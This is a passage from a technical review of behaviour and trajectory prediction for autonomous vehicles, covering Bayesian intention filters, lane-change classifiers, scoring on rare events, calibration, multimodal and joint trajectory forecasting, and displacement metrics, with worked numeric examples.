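Bayesian methods can also use evidence other than position, and what drivers usually do at that place. In the junction example, the ego vehicle is waiting to pull out as a car approaches with its right indicator on. If 20% of cars turn right there, and the indicator is on in 90% of turns and 2% of straight passes, then 200 of every 1,000 cars turn, 180 of them with the indicator on. The other 800 go straight, 16 of them with the indicator on. So 180 of the 196 signalling cars turn, and the probability that the approaching car will turn is about 0.92.

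The car then begins to slow down. If this kind of slowing is eight times as likely before a turn as before a straight pass, the odds of a turn rise from 11.25 to 1 (180:16) to 90 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. Whether that is high enough for the ego vehicle to pull out depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong prediction would be.

Both steps rest on assumptions that can fail. The 20% is specific to this junction. If the side road were a farm track that only 2% of cars used, the same indicator would give a probability of 0.48. The second step assumes that slowing and signalling are independent once the maneuver is known. If there is a petrol station just past the junction, drivers heading for it go straight on but signal right and slow down just as turning drivers do. If they make up half of the signalling cars that go straight, and drivers slow like this in 80% of turns and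 10% of other straight passes, the probability of a turn is 0.95 instead of 0.99. The car is then more than four times as likely to cross the ego vehicle's path as first calculated.

A Bayesian filter repeats the update at every time step and allows for drivers changing their minds. Kılınç and colleagues use three states, keep lane, left and right, and the rule

$$P(I_t \mid O_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(O_t \mid I_t)\sum_{j} P(I_t \mid I_{t-1}=j)\,P(I_{t-1}=j \mid O_{1:t-1})$$

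where $I_t$ is the intention at time $t$ and $O_t$ is what the sensors observe. The sum carries the previous estimate forward, using the probability of switching from one intention to another. The factor in front then weights each intention by how well it explains the new observation.

The switching probability matters when the evidence reverses. If the car at the junction stops slowing, the next three readings might each be five times as likely for a car going straight. Without switching, the probability of a turn falls from 0.99 to 0.42. With a 1% chance of switching at each step, it falls to 0.25, because early evidence then counts for less. Brown and colleagues describe this trade-off more generally. Methods that update an old estimate can use information from far back, but they may be slow to discard it when a driver does something new. Methods that start afresh from the last few seconds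 avoid this delay but react more to noise.

Sequence classifiers learn to map a window of motion directly to a maneuver, without an explicit probabilistic model. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) were the standard choice for years. An LSTM updates a set of internal numbers at each frame in the window, and a final layer converts the last set into one probability per maneuver. Mozaffari and colleagues describe LSTM classifiers for T-junctions, roundabouts and highways, including one that predicts a car's direction up to 150 m before an intersection. Transformers compare all the frames in the window with one another and learn which comparisons matter.

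Transformers have brought only modest gains in lane-change prediction. In the comparison by De Cristofaro and colleagues, a convolutional network did best at a maximum time of 3 s, with 97.5%, followed by the best transformer at 96.9% and the best LSTM at 95.7%. At 6 s the transformer led with 85.2%, against 83.1% and 81.4% for the other two. Every architecture's result fell by more than 11 percentage points when the maximum time doubled, far more than the differences between architectures.

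Older methods also remain competitive. Kılınç and colleagues combined their filter with gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and reached 95.2% at 4 s and 89.2% at 6 s. They quote 92.5% and 83.9% for the transformer, although the two teams probably tested on different samples from HighD. Shi and colleagues also found that boosted trees outperformed their LSTM at every horizon.

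### Scores when the event is rare

Accuracy is a misleading score for lane-change prediction because most moments of highway driving contain no lane change. If 20 of 1,000 time windows precede a lane change, a program that always outputs "keep lane" is 98% accurate but misses every lane change. A detector that finds 90% of the lane changes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other windows correctly flags 18 lane changes and wrongly flags 49 windows. It is far more useful, but its accuracy is lower, at 94.9%.

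Precision, recall and F1 describe this detector better:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

$TP$ is the number of lane changes the predictor flagged (18), $FP$ the number of false alarms (49) and $FN$ the number of lane changes it missed (2). Recall is 18/20, or 90%. Precision is 18/67, or about 27%, so almost three out of four alarms are false. F1 is 0.41. A planner that braked at every alarm would brake unnecessarily 49 times out of 67.

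The rarity in this example is realistic. In HighD, Shi and colleagues counted up to 250 "keep lane" samples for each left change and each right change at a horizon of 1 s, and about 80 at 3 s. They trained on four recording sites and tested on others. They did the same with exiD, a similar set of German recordings from places where ramps join and leave the highway and lane changes are much more common. The table gives the results for their boosted trees. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, so each class counts equally, however rare.

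| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighD, accuracy | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| HighD, macro F1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| HighD, F1 for left changes | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| exiD, accuracy | 96.1% | 89.5% | 81.2% |
| exiD, macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

On HighD, accuracy barely changes as the prediction horizon grows from 1 to 3 s, while the F1 score for left lane changes drops by a tenth. With 80 lane-keeping samples for every left change and every right change, always predicting "keep lane" would be 97.6% accurate.

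*Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) reports the same pattern with higher scores. As the prediction horizon grows from 1 s to 3 s, macro F1 falls from 0.95 to 0.89 on HighD and from 0.94 to 0.85 on exiD, which covers traffic near ramps. The paper attributes the steeper fall on exiD to drivers who revise their plans as gaps open and close. If that is right, better sensors or larger networks can recover only part of the loss, because some of these drivers have not yet decided whether to change lanes.

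Many studies test on balanced data, which makes precision look better than it would be on the road, where lane changes are rare. Kılınç and colleagues report a precision of 98.7% for left changes at 4 s, on a test set with equal numbers of the three classes. Their classifier wrongly flagged 1.7% of the "keep lane" windows as lane changes. If the ratio of "keep lane" to left to right windows were 80:1:1, lane changes would make up 2.4% of windows, and the same error rates would give a precision of about 58%.

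Accuracy also varies by location. In *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on exiD to predict lane changes up to 4 s ahead. It was 85.4% accurate on other exiD data and 71.9% accurate on highways in Hong Kong. A network trained on Hong Kong data reached only 75.6% there, so most of the gap comes from the Hong Kong recordings being harder to predict, at least for this network. Training on exiD instead of Hong Kong data accounts for less than four points.

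### Warning time and calibration

A correct prediction is of little use if it arrives too late, so some researchers also report the warning time, which is how long before the maneuver the correct prediction appears. Hu, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Vehicle Semantic Intention and Motion*, report an average warning time of 1.96 s on NGSIM's recordings from Highway 101, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. They measured it back from the moment the car's centre crosses the line. For the drifting car described earlier, the warning would come about 0.4 s after the car had passed the 0.2 m mark. The average covers only the lane changes that their method predicted correctly, so missed ones do not lower it. They also chose the alarm threshold using the test data, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data.

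Kılınç and colleagues use a stricter measure, counting a lane change as detected only if the correct prediction appears at least a set time before the crossing, such as 1 s, and holds until then. A prediction that flickers fails this test and would also be hard to plan with. Carrying forward the estimate from only the previous 0.2 s greatly increased the share of lane changes detected with a 1 s lead time. The filter also changed its prediction about a third less often than a classifier that received the same frames all at once, with similar accuracy.

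The planner also needs a measure of how reliable the predicted probabilities are. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, the car changes lane in about 80% of the cases where the predicted probability of a lane change is 0.8. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of predictions with similar stated probabilities, weighted by group size. For Kılınç and colleagues' boosted trees, this error fell from 0.056 to 0.022 after isotonic regression, which adjusts the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies without changing their order. Before the correction, the gap was much larger than average for stated probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4, where the car changed lane much more often than predicted.

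A predictor calibrated on one mix of data does not stay calibrated on another. Suppose a predictor is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set, where two thirds of the windows are lane changes, and it gives one window a lane-change probability of 0.9. The evidence in that window has raised the odds of a lane change from 2 to 1 to 9 to 1, a factor of 4.5. On a road with the 80:1:1 ratio, the odds start at 1 to 40, so the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.10. A planner that used the 0.9 without correcting it would react to many lane changes that never happened.

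### Yield or pass first

Yielding involves two vehicles, so labelling it requires data on both. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) labels the other driver as yielding if the ego vehicle completes its lane change before the other car passes, and as not yielding if the other car passes first. This rule is easy to apply, but it gives the same label to a driver who eases off to make room and one who brakes hard because somebody cut in. The label therefore depends partly on how boldly the merging car moved. The planner needs a conditional prediction, the probability that this driver will make room if the ego vehicle starts to move over now.

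The same paper finds that drivers who yielded had more prosocial orientations. As with the 92 merges, this is weak evidence of a lasting trait if each driver's orientation was estimated from the same encounter.

Two outcomes, yielding and going, are also too few. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026), which generates test scenes for driving software, includes a third, in which the other car yields and then goes. An oncoming driver who wants to turn left might wait briefly, then turn across the ego vehicle's path. A prediction of "yields" would be right for the first second or two but dangerous once the driver starts to turn.

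Drivers often signal their intentions to each other, but the signals are ambiguous. In one example in *DriveFoundry*, an oncoming car flashes its headlights while the ego vehicle waits to turn left. *DriveFoundry* recommends judging the car's position and movement rather than assuming it is giving way, because the flash may be a warning. In Bayesian terms, a flash is evidence of yielding only to the extent that drivers who yield flash more often than drivers who don't. In the same example, *DriveFoundry* also warns against assuming the way is clear once the first oncoming car has passed, since another may be close behind.

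Predicting each car's maneuver separately can produce impossible combinations. If two drivers approach a narrow gap and each has a 0.6 probability of going first, treating them as independent gives a 0.36 probability that both do. Drivers usually settle who goes first before they meet. Brown and colleagues describe game-theoretic models that evaluate each driver's possible intentions together with the others', and some exclude combinations that are likely to conflict. Game-theoretic models can become too slow in heavy traffic.

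They also need data on interactions, which is scarce. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) used 132 minutes of drone recordings from two junctions in Florida, or about 238,000 frames at 30 frames per second. Only 819 usable frames contained a conflict between a left-turning car and one going straight.

### When the right answer is not on the list

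A standard classifier's probabilities add up to 1 across its list of maneuvers, so it cannot output "none of these". If a driver makes a U-turn and the list has only left, right and straight, the network may output "left" with high confidence. Public datasets make such gaps likely. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 17 datasets in *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes* and found that the vehicle labels were mostly lane changes. Nobody had labelled some of the most dangerous actions, such as driving the wrong way.

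Some systems use the map to shorten the list of possible maneuvers, so they consider only a right turn for a car in a right-turn lane. This is usually correct and saves computation, but it excludes illegal maneuvers. A maneuver with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the car does next, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence. Before a Cruise robotaxi crashed while turning left in 2022, an oncoming car had gone straight on from a right-turn lane. Giving illegal maneuvers a small prior, such as 0.01, lets later evidence raise their probability.

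Labels based on line crossings also don't work well for aborted lane changes. If a driver moves half a metre towards the next lane, sees a car there and comes back without crossing the line, the label is "keep lane". A detector's alarm then counts as a false positive, even though it was useful to the car in the neighbouring lane.

A maneuver classifier can depend heavily on one type of road. Mozaffari and colleagues describe one for a T-junction whose three classes are the exits "east", "west" and "south". Even a correct label leaves the timing and place of a maneuver vague. "Changes left within 4 s" gives the latest time for the lane change but not which gap the car will enter.

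Defenders of maneuver prediction reply that these are faults of particular lists of maneuvers. Mozaffari and colleagues suggest using finer classes, such as sharp and normal lane changes, and combining the maneuvers of all relevant road types in one set. Both remedies require a larger model and more data.

Even a large dataset like HighD can yield few usable examples of lane changes. It covers more than 110,000 vehicles, but when De Cristofaro and colleagues required 3 s of past motion and lane changes up to 6 s ahead, only 1,820 left changes and 2,015 right changes had long enough tracks. If 5% of the left changes were sharp, that class would have 91 examples. With a fifth of the data held back for testing, the score for sharp left changes would be based on about 18 cases.

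Collecting data in more places helps. When De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues trained one transformer on both the German and the Hong Kong recordings, it reached 86.3% in Germany and 76.0% in Hong Kong, in each case slightly better than a network trained on that place alone. But both sets cover highways, so this doesn't show that one model can handle highways and city junctions equally well.

Hu and colleagues instead define a single set of classes meant to apply to any type of road. Their network predicts which "insertion area" a car will enter. An area is either a gap between two vehicles or the entrance or exit of a lane. On a highway, the areas are the gaps in the neighbouring lanes and the space ahead in the car's own lane. At a junction, they would include the lanes leading out of it. For each area, the network outputs a probability and a distribution over where in the area the car will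 arrive and when, which supplies some of the missing timing. Hu and colleagues tested the network only on a highway, so its use at junctions remains a proposal.

For the car at the junction, such a prediction might be that it will enter the side road in 4.5 s, with probability 0.99. This would give the planner the time and place at which the maneuver ends, but the planner would still have to compute where the car will be during the 4 s that the ego vehicle needs to join the road.

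## Predicting trajectories: positions at each time step

*Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) defines a path as a sequence of positions and a trajectory as a path with timing. The ego vehicle at the junction needs the timing because its path shares a few metres of road with that of a car going straight on, and the two cars conflict only if they are both there at the same time.

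### What goes in and what comes out

Public benchmarks set the format for most research. In Waymo's *Motion Prediction* task, a model receives a map and the last 1 s of tracks, and predicts the positions of up to eight road users for the next 8 s. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* task covers two road users that affect each other. A model may output up to six predictions, each with a confidence value and 16 positions per road user, one every half second. Argoverse 2 contains about 250,000 scenes from six US cities. Its models receive 5 s of tracks and predict the next 6 s, at ten samples a second (*Mind the Noise*, 2026).

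Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, list the inputs of a Waymo research model that predicts 11 s ahead:

- the position, heading, velocity and size of each road user over the past 5 s
- the road, as short line segments with a direction and a type
- the position and recent states of each traffic light, with a confidence for each state

The list does not include indicator lights, so this model could not use the signal that raised the probability of a right turn from 0.20 to 0.92 in the junction example.

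The tracks of neighbouring vehicles can give early warning of a change in the target vehicle's motion. In an example from Mozaffari and colleagues, the second car ahead of the target vehicle accelerates in a traffic jam. The target vehicle will probably speed up soon, even if the car directly in front of it has not yet done so.

Designers also choose the origin of the coordinates. If it is the ego vehicle, the same right turn produces different numbers depending on where the target vehicle is and which way it faces, and the network has to learn that these describe the same maneuver. If each target vehicle has its own origin, similar turns produce similar numbers, but the software has to process the scene again for every vehicle. Baniodeh and colleagues use one origin for the whole scene, whereas *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) uses one per road user.

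### Constant velocity and the bicycle model

The simplest predictor assumes that the vehicle keeps its present velocity:

$$x(t)=x_0+v_x t,\qquad y(t)=y_0+v_y t$$

If the driver brakes at a rate $a$, this prediction is wrong by $\tfrac12 at^2$. For the car at the junction, which slows at about 1.7 m/s² before turning, the error is 0.9 m after 1 s, 3.4 m after 2 s and almost 14 m after 4 s.

For cars that are turning, engineers use the kinematic bicycle model. It treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another, and assumes that neither slides sideways:

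$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=\frac{v}{L}\tan\delta,\qquad \dot v=a$$

Here $(x,y)$ is the centre of the rear axle, $\theta$ the heading, $v$ the speed, $L$ the distance between the axles and $\delta$ the steering angle. The software estimates these values from the track, holds $a$ and $\delta$ constant, and integrates the equations in small time steps.

Suppose a car starts a 90° turn at 5 m/s on a circle with a radius of 10 m. A constant-velocity prediction made at the start of the turn is wrong by 1.2 m after 1 s and 4.9 m after 2 s. The bicycle model has no error over those 2 s if the driver holds the steering wheel still. But the driver completes the turn after 3.1 s and straightens out, while the predicted path continues round the circle. After 6 s, the predicted car is 9.6 m from the real one and faces almost opposite to its direction at the start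 of the turn.

Neither model accounts for the driver's next decision. This hardly matters for about a second, because a heavy vehicle cannot change its speed or direction much in that time. On an open highway, drivers keep nearly the same speed and direction for longer, which helps explain why assuming constant speed worked so well over 5 s in the HighD test described earlier. Some newer systems still include constant velocity as a component. For example, *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (Wang, 2026) reserves one of a neural network's six modes for it.

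### Why a single forecast lands between two futures

A neural network can learn from recordings what drivers tend to do next. But if it outputs only one trajectory, it fails when drivers have two options. The usual training loss is the squared distance between the predicted position $\hat y$ and the recorded position $y$, and the prediction with the lowest average loss is the mean of the recorded positions:

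$$\arg\min_{\hat y}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}[y]$$

Suppose a car approaches a crossroads in a lane marked for both straight on and left. In 4 s it will be 20 m ahead if it goes straight, or 6 m ahead and 14 m to the left if it turns. If half the recorded drivers do each, the mean position is 13 m ahead and 7 m to the left, which is on the pavement at the corner. Predicting that position gives an average squared error of 98 m². Predicting either of the two real positions gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 392 m² the other half, which averages 196 m². Training to minimise average squared error therefore moves the prediction onto the pavement.

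If 80% of drivers go straight and the rest turn left, a model trained to minimize the squared distance between predicted and actual positions predicts the mean position, 17.2 m ahead and 2.8 m to the left. With lanes 3.5 m wide, that point is in the oncoming lane. Minimizing the distance instead of its square would move the prediction onto the straight path, but the forecast would no longer include the left turn.

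### Mixtures and winner-take-all training

The usual remedy is to predict several modes as a Gaussian mixture, which gives each possible future $y$ a probability density:

$$p(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal N\!\left(y_t;\,\hat y_{k,t},\,\Sigma_{k,t}\right)$$

Mode $k$ has probability $p_k$ and predicted position $\hat y_{k,t}$ at time $t$, and the covariance $\Sigma_{k,t}$ describes the uncertainty around that position. Training maximises the log density of the recorded future under these modes. At the crossroads, one mode can follow the straight path and another the left turn.

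According to *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026), training directly on this likelihood often makes all the modes nearly identical. The formula also treats deviations at successive times as independent once the mode is fixed. If a car starts late and is 2 m behind its predicted position at 3 s, it will almost certainly still be behind at 3.5 s, but the formula counts the late start as several separate errors.

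Many systems use winner-take-all training instead. For each recorded scene:

1. The network outputs $K$ trajectories with probabilities.
2. The software finds the trajectory $k^*$ that is closest to the recorded future.
3. The update moves only that trajectory closer and raises its probability.

The loss for one scene is

$$\mathcal L=-\log p_{k^*}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\mathcal N\!\left(y_t;\,\hat y_{k^*,t},\,\Sigma_{k^*,t}\right),\qquad k^*=\arg\min_k\lVert\hat y_k-y\rVert$$

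A predicted trajectory that initially lies slightly to the left is closest to the recorded left turns, so training moves it towards them, while another moves towards the straight paths. Wu and colleagues show that each trajectory ends up at the mean of the recorded futures closest to it, as in K-means clustering, a standard way of dividing data into groups.

This training makes the probabilities less informative. Models often output 64 trajectories, so several of them represent the same maneuver. Suppose a right turn has a probability of 0.6, split among twelve trajectories at 0.05 each, and going straight has 0.4, split between two at 0.2 each. The two most probable trajectories both go straight, so a planner that keeps only those two discards the right turn, even though it is the more likely maneuver.

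Wu and colleagues measured the effect on nuScenes, another public dataset. When they kept only the five most probable of the 64 trajectories from a model called MTR, the closest of the five ended an average of 5.4 m from the true position. Grouping neighbouring trajectories and taking the probability-weighted average of each group instead reduced this distance to 2.8 m. A network they trained to output only five trajectories reached 2.9 m.

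Merging trajectories brings back some of the averaging problem, because an averaged trajectory can be fairly close to several futures without matching any of them. On Waymo's data, merging cut the Wayformer model's final error from 11.0 m to 5.0 m but raised the share of cases in which all five trajectories missed from 70% to 76%.

Wu and colleagues also held the trajectories fixed and retrained only their probabilities. They divided the credit among the trajectories according to how well each fit the recorded future, instead of giving it all to the closest one. When they again kept the five most probable trajectories, Wayformer's final error was 31% lower on nuScenes but only 6% lower on Waymo's data.

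### Samples, motion tokens and occupancy maps

A generative model turns random numbers into possible futures. One type, the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), learns to summarise each recorded future as a short code and to predict which codes are likely, given the past and the map. On the road, it randomly samples codes from this prediction and decodes each into trajectories. Diffusion models, like the one in *SocialTraj*, are another type of generative model.

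These models can produce any number of futures, but a set of samples can easily miss rare ones. A future with a 2% chance is absent from about 27% of sets of 64 samples and 89% of sets of six. Diffusion models also need many refinement steps. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a heavy burden for real-time use in a car.

MotionLM predicts motion the way a language model predicts text. It divides movement into a finite list of small steps, called motion tokens, and repeatedly predicts the next token for each road user. In the version that Baniodeh and colleagues use, the probability of a joint future is

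$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T\mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{m=1}^{M}p\!\left(a_t^m\mid A_{<t},S\right)$$

$S$ is the scene, $a_t^m$ is the token of road user $m$ at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ contains all road users' earlier tokens. Each token encodes the change in displacement from the previous step, so a token of zero means constant velocity. A car braking at a steady 1.7 m/s² covers about 0.4 m less in each half second than in the previous one, so its token is the one nearest to −0.4 m. The model can give high probabilities to both "brake" and "carry on" without averaging them.

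However, an early wrong token shifts every later position. The model also picks each road user's token independently within each half-second step, so two cars can start into the same gap, and neither can react until the next step. Each run produces only one future, so for benchmark scoring Baniodeh and colleagues draw 64 and merge them into 12.

An occupancy map divides the area into cells and gives the probability that something occupies each cell at each time step. It does not contain individual trajectories. An 80 m square with 0.5 m cells has 25,600 cells per time step, whereas six trajectories need only 12 coordinates. However, the map can represent a vehicle of any shape, or one that might be anywhere along a curve.

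The occupancy map does not record which vehicle would occupy a cell, or how a vehicle's position at one time relates to its position at the next. Suppose the ego vehicle's planned path passes through five cells at five successive times, and each cell has a 10% chance of being occupied when the vehicle reaches it. The same map is consistent with a collision risk of 10%, if all five cells are occupied in the same possible future, or 50%, if each is occupied in a different one.

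### Two cars at a merge

Car A is on a ramp and car B is in the through lane, and both would reach the merge point in about 3 s. Usually, either A joins ahead and B slows, or B holds its speed and A drops back. The probabilities might be as follows (invented for illustration):

| | B holds its speed | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| A joins ahead | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| A drops back | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Marginal prediction treats each car separately. It gives A a 0.55 probability of joining ahead and B a 0.42 probability of holding its speed. Each future is plausible, but together they would put the two cars in the same place. Multiplying the separate probabilities overstates the probability of a conflict, as it did for the two drivers at the narrow gap, giving 0.23 instead of 0.02. An ego vehicle following the two cars might then brake hard for a collision that drivers almost always avoid.

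Joint prediction outputs combinations of the vehicles' futures, but the number of combinations multiplies with each added vehicle, as it does for driver types. Eight vehicles with six modes each have about 1.7 million combinations. Mozaffari and colleagues report that many researchers ignored the dependence between vehicles' futures to save computation.

Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, compared ways of producing joint predictions on Argoverse 2, using versions of the same basic network. Recombination scores combinations of separate predictions by multiplying their confidences, and keeps the top six. A scene-level loss applies winner-take-all training to whole scenes, so the winner is the scene that best fits all the road users at once. They also tested a CVAE that samples whole scenes. The table gives the error for the best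 of six predicted scenes.

| Method | Final position error | Collision rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombined marginal predictions | 2.46 m | 0.94% | 32 ms |
| Scene-level loss, same network | 2.52 m | 0.93% | 16 ms |
| Scene-level loss, transformer decoder | 2.20 m | 0.85% | 20 ms |
| CVAE | 2.01 m | 1.53% | 23 ms |

Changing the loss alone made the positions slightly less accurate. The improvement came with a larger decoder (the part of the network that produces the trajectories) that let the six scenes influence one another. The CVAE had the smallest position error but the highest collision rate, so even a joint predictor can output scenes in which cars collide.

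It is less clear how much joint prediction helps a planner. Wang broke the link between a joint predictor's futures for the ego vehicle and those for the surrounding traffic, without changing either set of futures or its probabilities. With the study's main settings, this changed the planner's choice in 3.0% of cases and had no clear effect on the outcomes. The test was limited because the network had only about 121,000 parameters and the recorded traffic could not react to the planner's choices. The usual accuracy scores were identical for both versions, even though the planner sometimes chose differently. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) also warns that scores for individual road users can hide inconsistent joint predictions.

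### From MultiPath to the models of 2026

MultiPath (2019) started from a fixed set of typical trajectories, called anchors, and predicted a probability and a correction for each. Wu and colleagues credit it with introducing winner-take-all training to the field. MTR (Motion Transformer, 2022) starts from likely end points, refines a trajectory towards each, and prunes the resulting 64 candidates. MotionLM (2023) used no anchors and ranked first on Waymo's leaderboard for predicting the motion of interacting road users.

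Zhou, Hu and colleagues address near-duplicate trajectories by generating trajectories one at a time. Each trajectory depends on the earlier ones, so later ones can cover options that are still missing. During training, the winner is the first trajectory within a set distance of the recorded future, even if a later one is closer. This improved the ranking of the trajectories and added less than 2 cm to the average position error.

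Generating six trajectories one after another took 143 ms, compared with 69 ms for a model that produced them all at once. A faster version computes them in parallel while keeping the dependence between them, and it won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge. Its final position error of 1.69 m was the lowest in the published comparison, and the next lowest was 2.09 m. In 38% of cases, however, none of its six predictions placed all the road users close enough to their true positions to count as correct.

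Waymo is not running formal competitions in 2026, but on its *Challenges* page it invites researchers to keep submitting to its leaderboards. *IMR* (2026) reports first place in the Argoverse 2 multi-agent benchmark with a model that builds each trajectory in segments.

Larger models and datasets also improve predictions. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The lowest loss for a given amount of training computation $C$ followed a power law plus a constant:

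$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty,\qquad b<0$$

One study found that the best way to use ten times the computation was to train a model with about 4.3 times as many parameters on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation. Their small size is useful in a car, where a prediction has to be ready in a fraction of a second. Drawing more samples from a small model could also match the performance of a larger one, but only up to a point.

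As the models grew, they made smaller position errors and failed less often in 30-second simulations in which they drove the ego vehicle. A run counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Several earlier studies had found that better scores on recorded data did not lead to better simulated driving. Baniodeh and colleagues note that those studies compared different designs, while theirs changed only the scale. They also caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a power law for position errors or driving failures.

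The constant $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however much computation Baniodeh and colleagues added. Some of it may come from real unpredictability in traffic, but they suspect the main causes are limited data, overlapping training examples and the basic set of inputs. If the inputs are an important cause, adding camera images that show indicator lights could help more than enlarging the network.

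### Where trajectory predictions fail

Unusual vehicles, such as articulated lorries, do not move as the single rigid box that most predictors assume. When an articulated lorry turns, its trailer follows a tighter curve than the tractor. If the tractor's rear axle follows a circle with a radius of 12 m and the trailer's axle is 8 m behind the coupling above that axle, the trailer's axle settles onto a circle with a radius of $\sqrt{12^2-8^2}\approx 8.9$ m. A predictor that moves one box along the tractor's path would therefore mark as free a strip about 3 m wide that the trailer will sweep through. Argoverse 2 tracks do not include vehicle dimensions, so networks trained on them cannot use those dimensions to learn this effect. Wang had to assume that every car is 4.8 m long and every bus 12 m.

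A trajectory predictor also has no output for a road user that the tracker has not found, such as a cyclist behind a parked van. Hidden vehicles can affect predictions for visible ones. In an example from Mozaffari and colleagues, the car ahead of the target vehicle changes lane out of the ego vehicle's sight, which leaves the target vehicle free to accelerate. Benchmarks can understate this problem. Argoverse 2, for example, combines observations from a fleet of vehicles and includes road users up to 250 m away, many of them beyond the line of sight of the ego vehicle's sensors.

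Benchmark tracks are also cleaner than those available on the road. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) notes that the large datasets generally rely on extensive processing after the drive to reduce detection and tracking errors. An ego vehicle has to predict from live tracks. At 14 m/s, a heading error of 3° moves a constant-velocity prediction 2.9 m sideways after 4 s, which is most of a lane's width. A tracker can also attach one car's history to another, but Rudenko and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume this does not happen. Baniodeh and colleagues found the ego vehicle's motion easier to predict than that of other vehicles, which they attribute to the absence of perception noise and hidden information.

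Some predicted trajectories are physically unrealistic. In one scene that Konstantinidis and colleagues examined, a car had to yield to another. One of the network's six predictions had both cars suddenly driving backwards, and another had them stopping abruptly. Winner-take-all training corrects only the prediction closest to the actual trajectory, so it does little to remove such outputs. Engineers can instead have the network output accelerations and steering angles, limit them, and compute the positions with the bicycle model. This prevents sideways jumps and impossibly tight turns, but the path can still run through a wall. The method also cannot predict skids, which occur in real driving.

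Models also make errors in unfamiliar places. Argoverse 2, for example, covers 2,220 km of road but only six cities. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that a single give-way sign can completely change how cars approach a junction, so a model that ignores signs and road layout will work poorly away from the roads it was trained on. Predicting only legal paths is as risky as listing only legal maneuvers because, as Abdel Madjid and colleagues note, drivers sometimes cross solid lines or go through red lights. More varied data helps; Baniodeh and colleagues cite a study of 30,000 hours of driving in which adding more rare scenarios brought significant gains.

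Predicted probabilities can be less reliable than they look. Waymo's benchmark uses only the ranking of confidence values, which do not have to add up to 1, so a leading model's "0.7" may not mean a 70% chance. Wu and colleagues note that uncertainties from Gaussian mixtures are often poorly calibrated in practice.

Even when the predicted maneuver is correct, the predicted positions can still be wrong. In the table for the junction example, the turning car is 7.7 m from the junction after 4 s. If the driver starts braking one second later and still reaches the junction at 5 m/s, the car is 4.7 m away after 4 s. Both are ordinary right turns, but the positions differ by 3 m, while the table gives positions to the nearest 0.1 m.

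## How trajectory predictions are scored, and what the scores say about driving

Most scores for trajectory predictors measure how far, in metres, the predicted positions lie from where the vehicle actually went. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat y_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert\hat y_T-y_T\rVert$$

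Here $\hat y_t$ is the predicted position at time step $t$, $y_t$ the true one, and $T$ the number of steps.

If a driver turns right at a junction as predicted but starts braking one second later than predicted, the car is 0.9, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.0 m closer to the junction than predicted after 1, 2, 3 and 4 s. The average displacement error (ADE) is then about 2.3 m and the final displacement error (FDE) is 3.0 m. If the car goes straight on instead, the ADE is 6.4 m and the FDE is 13.7 m. The first error is in the timing of the maneuver and the second is in the maneuver itself, but both are measured in metres and go into the same average.

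### Six guesses, one recorded future

When a predictor outputs several trajectories, benchmarks usually score only the one closest to the truth:

$$\text{minFDE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\lVert\hat y_{k,T}-y_T\rVert$$

The average error has a matching version, minADE$_K$. The scoring is lenient because a recording contains only one future. A driver who turned left might well have gone straight, so a predictor should not be penalized for including both options. With $K=1$, the score uses only the most probable trajectory. *PanguMotion* (2026) describes the $K=1$ score as measuring accuracy for practical decisions and the $K=6$ score as measuring coverage.

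The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the $K$ predicted trajectories comes close enough to the true one. Each benchmark sets its own threshold for this.

None of these best-of-six scores depends on the probabilities. The Brier-weighted final error adds a penalty based on $p$, the probability that the predictor gave to its closest trajectory:

$$\text{b-minFDE}_K=\text{minFDE}_K+(1-p)^2$$

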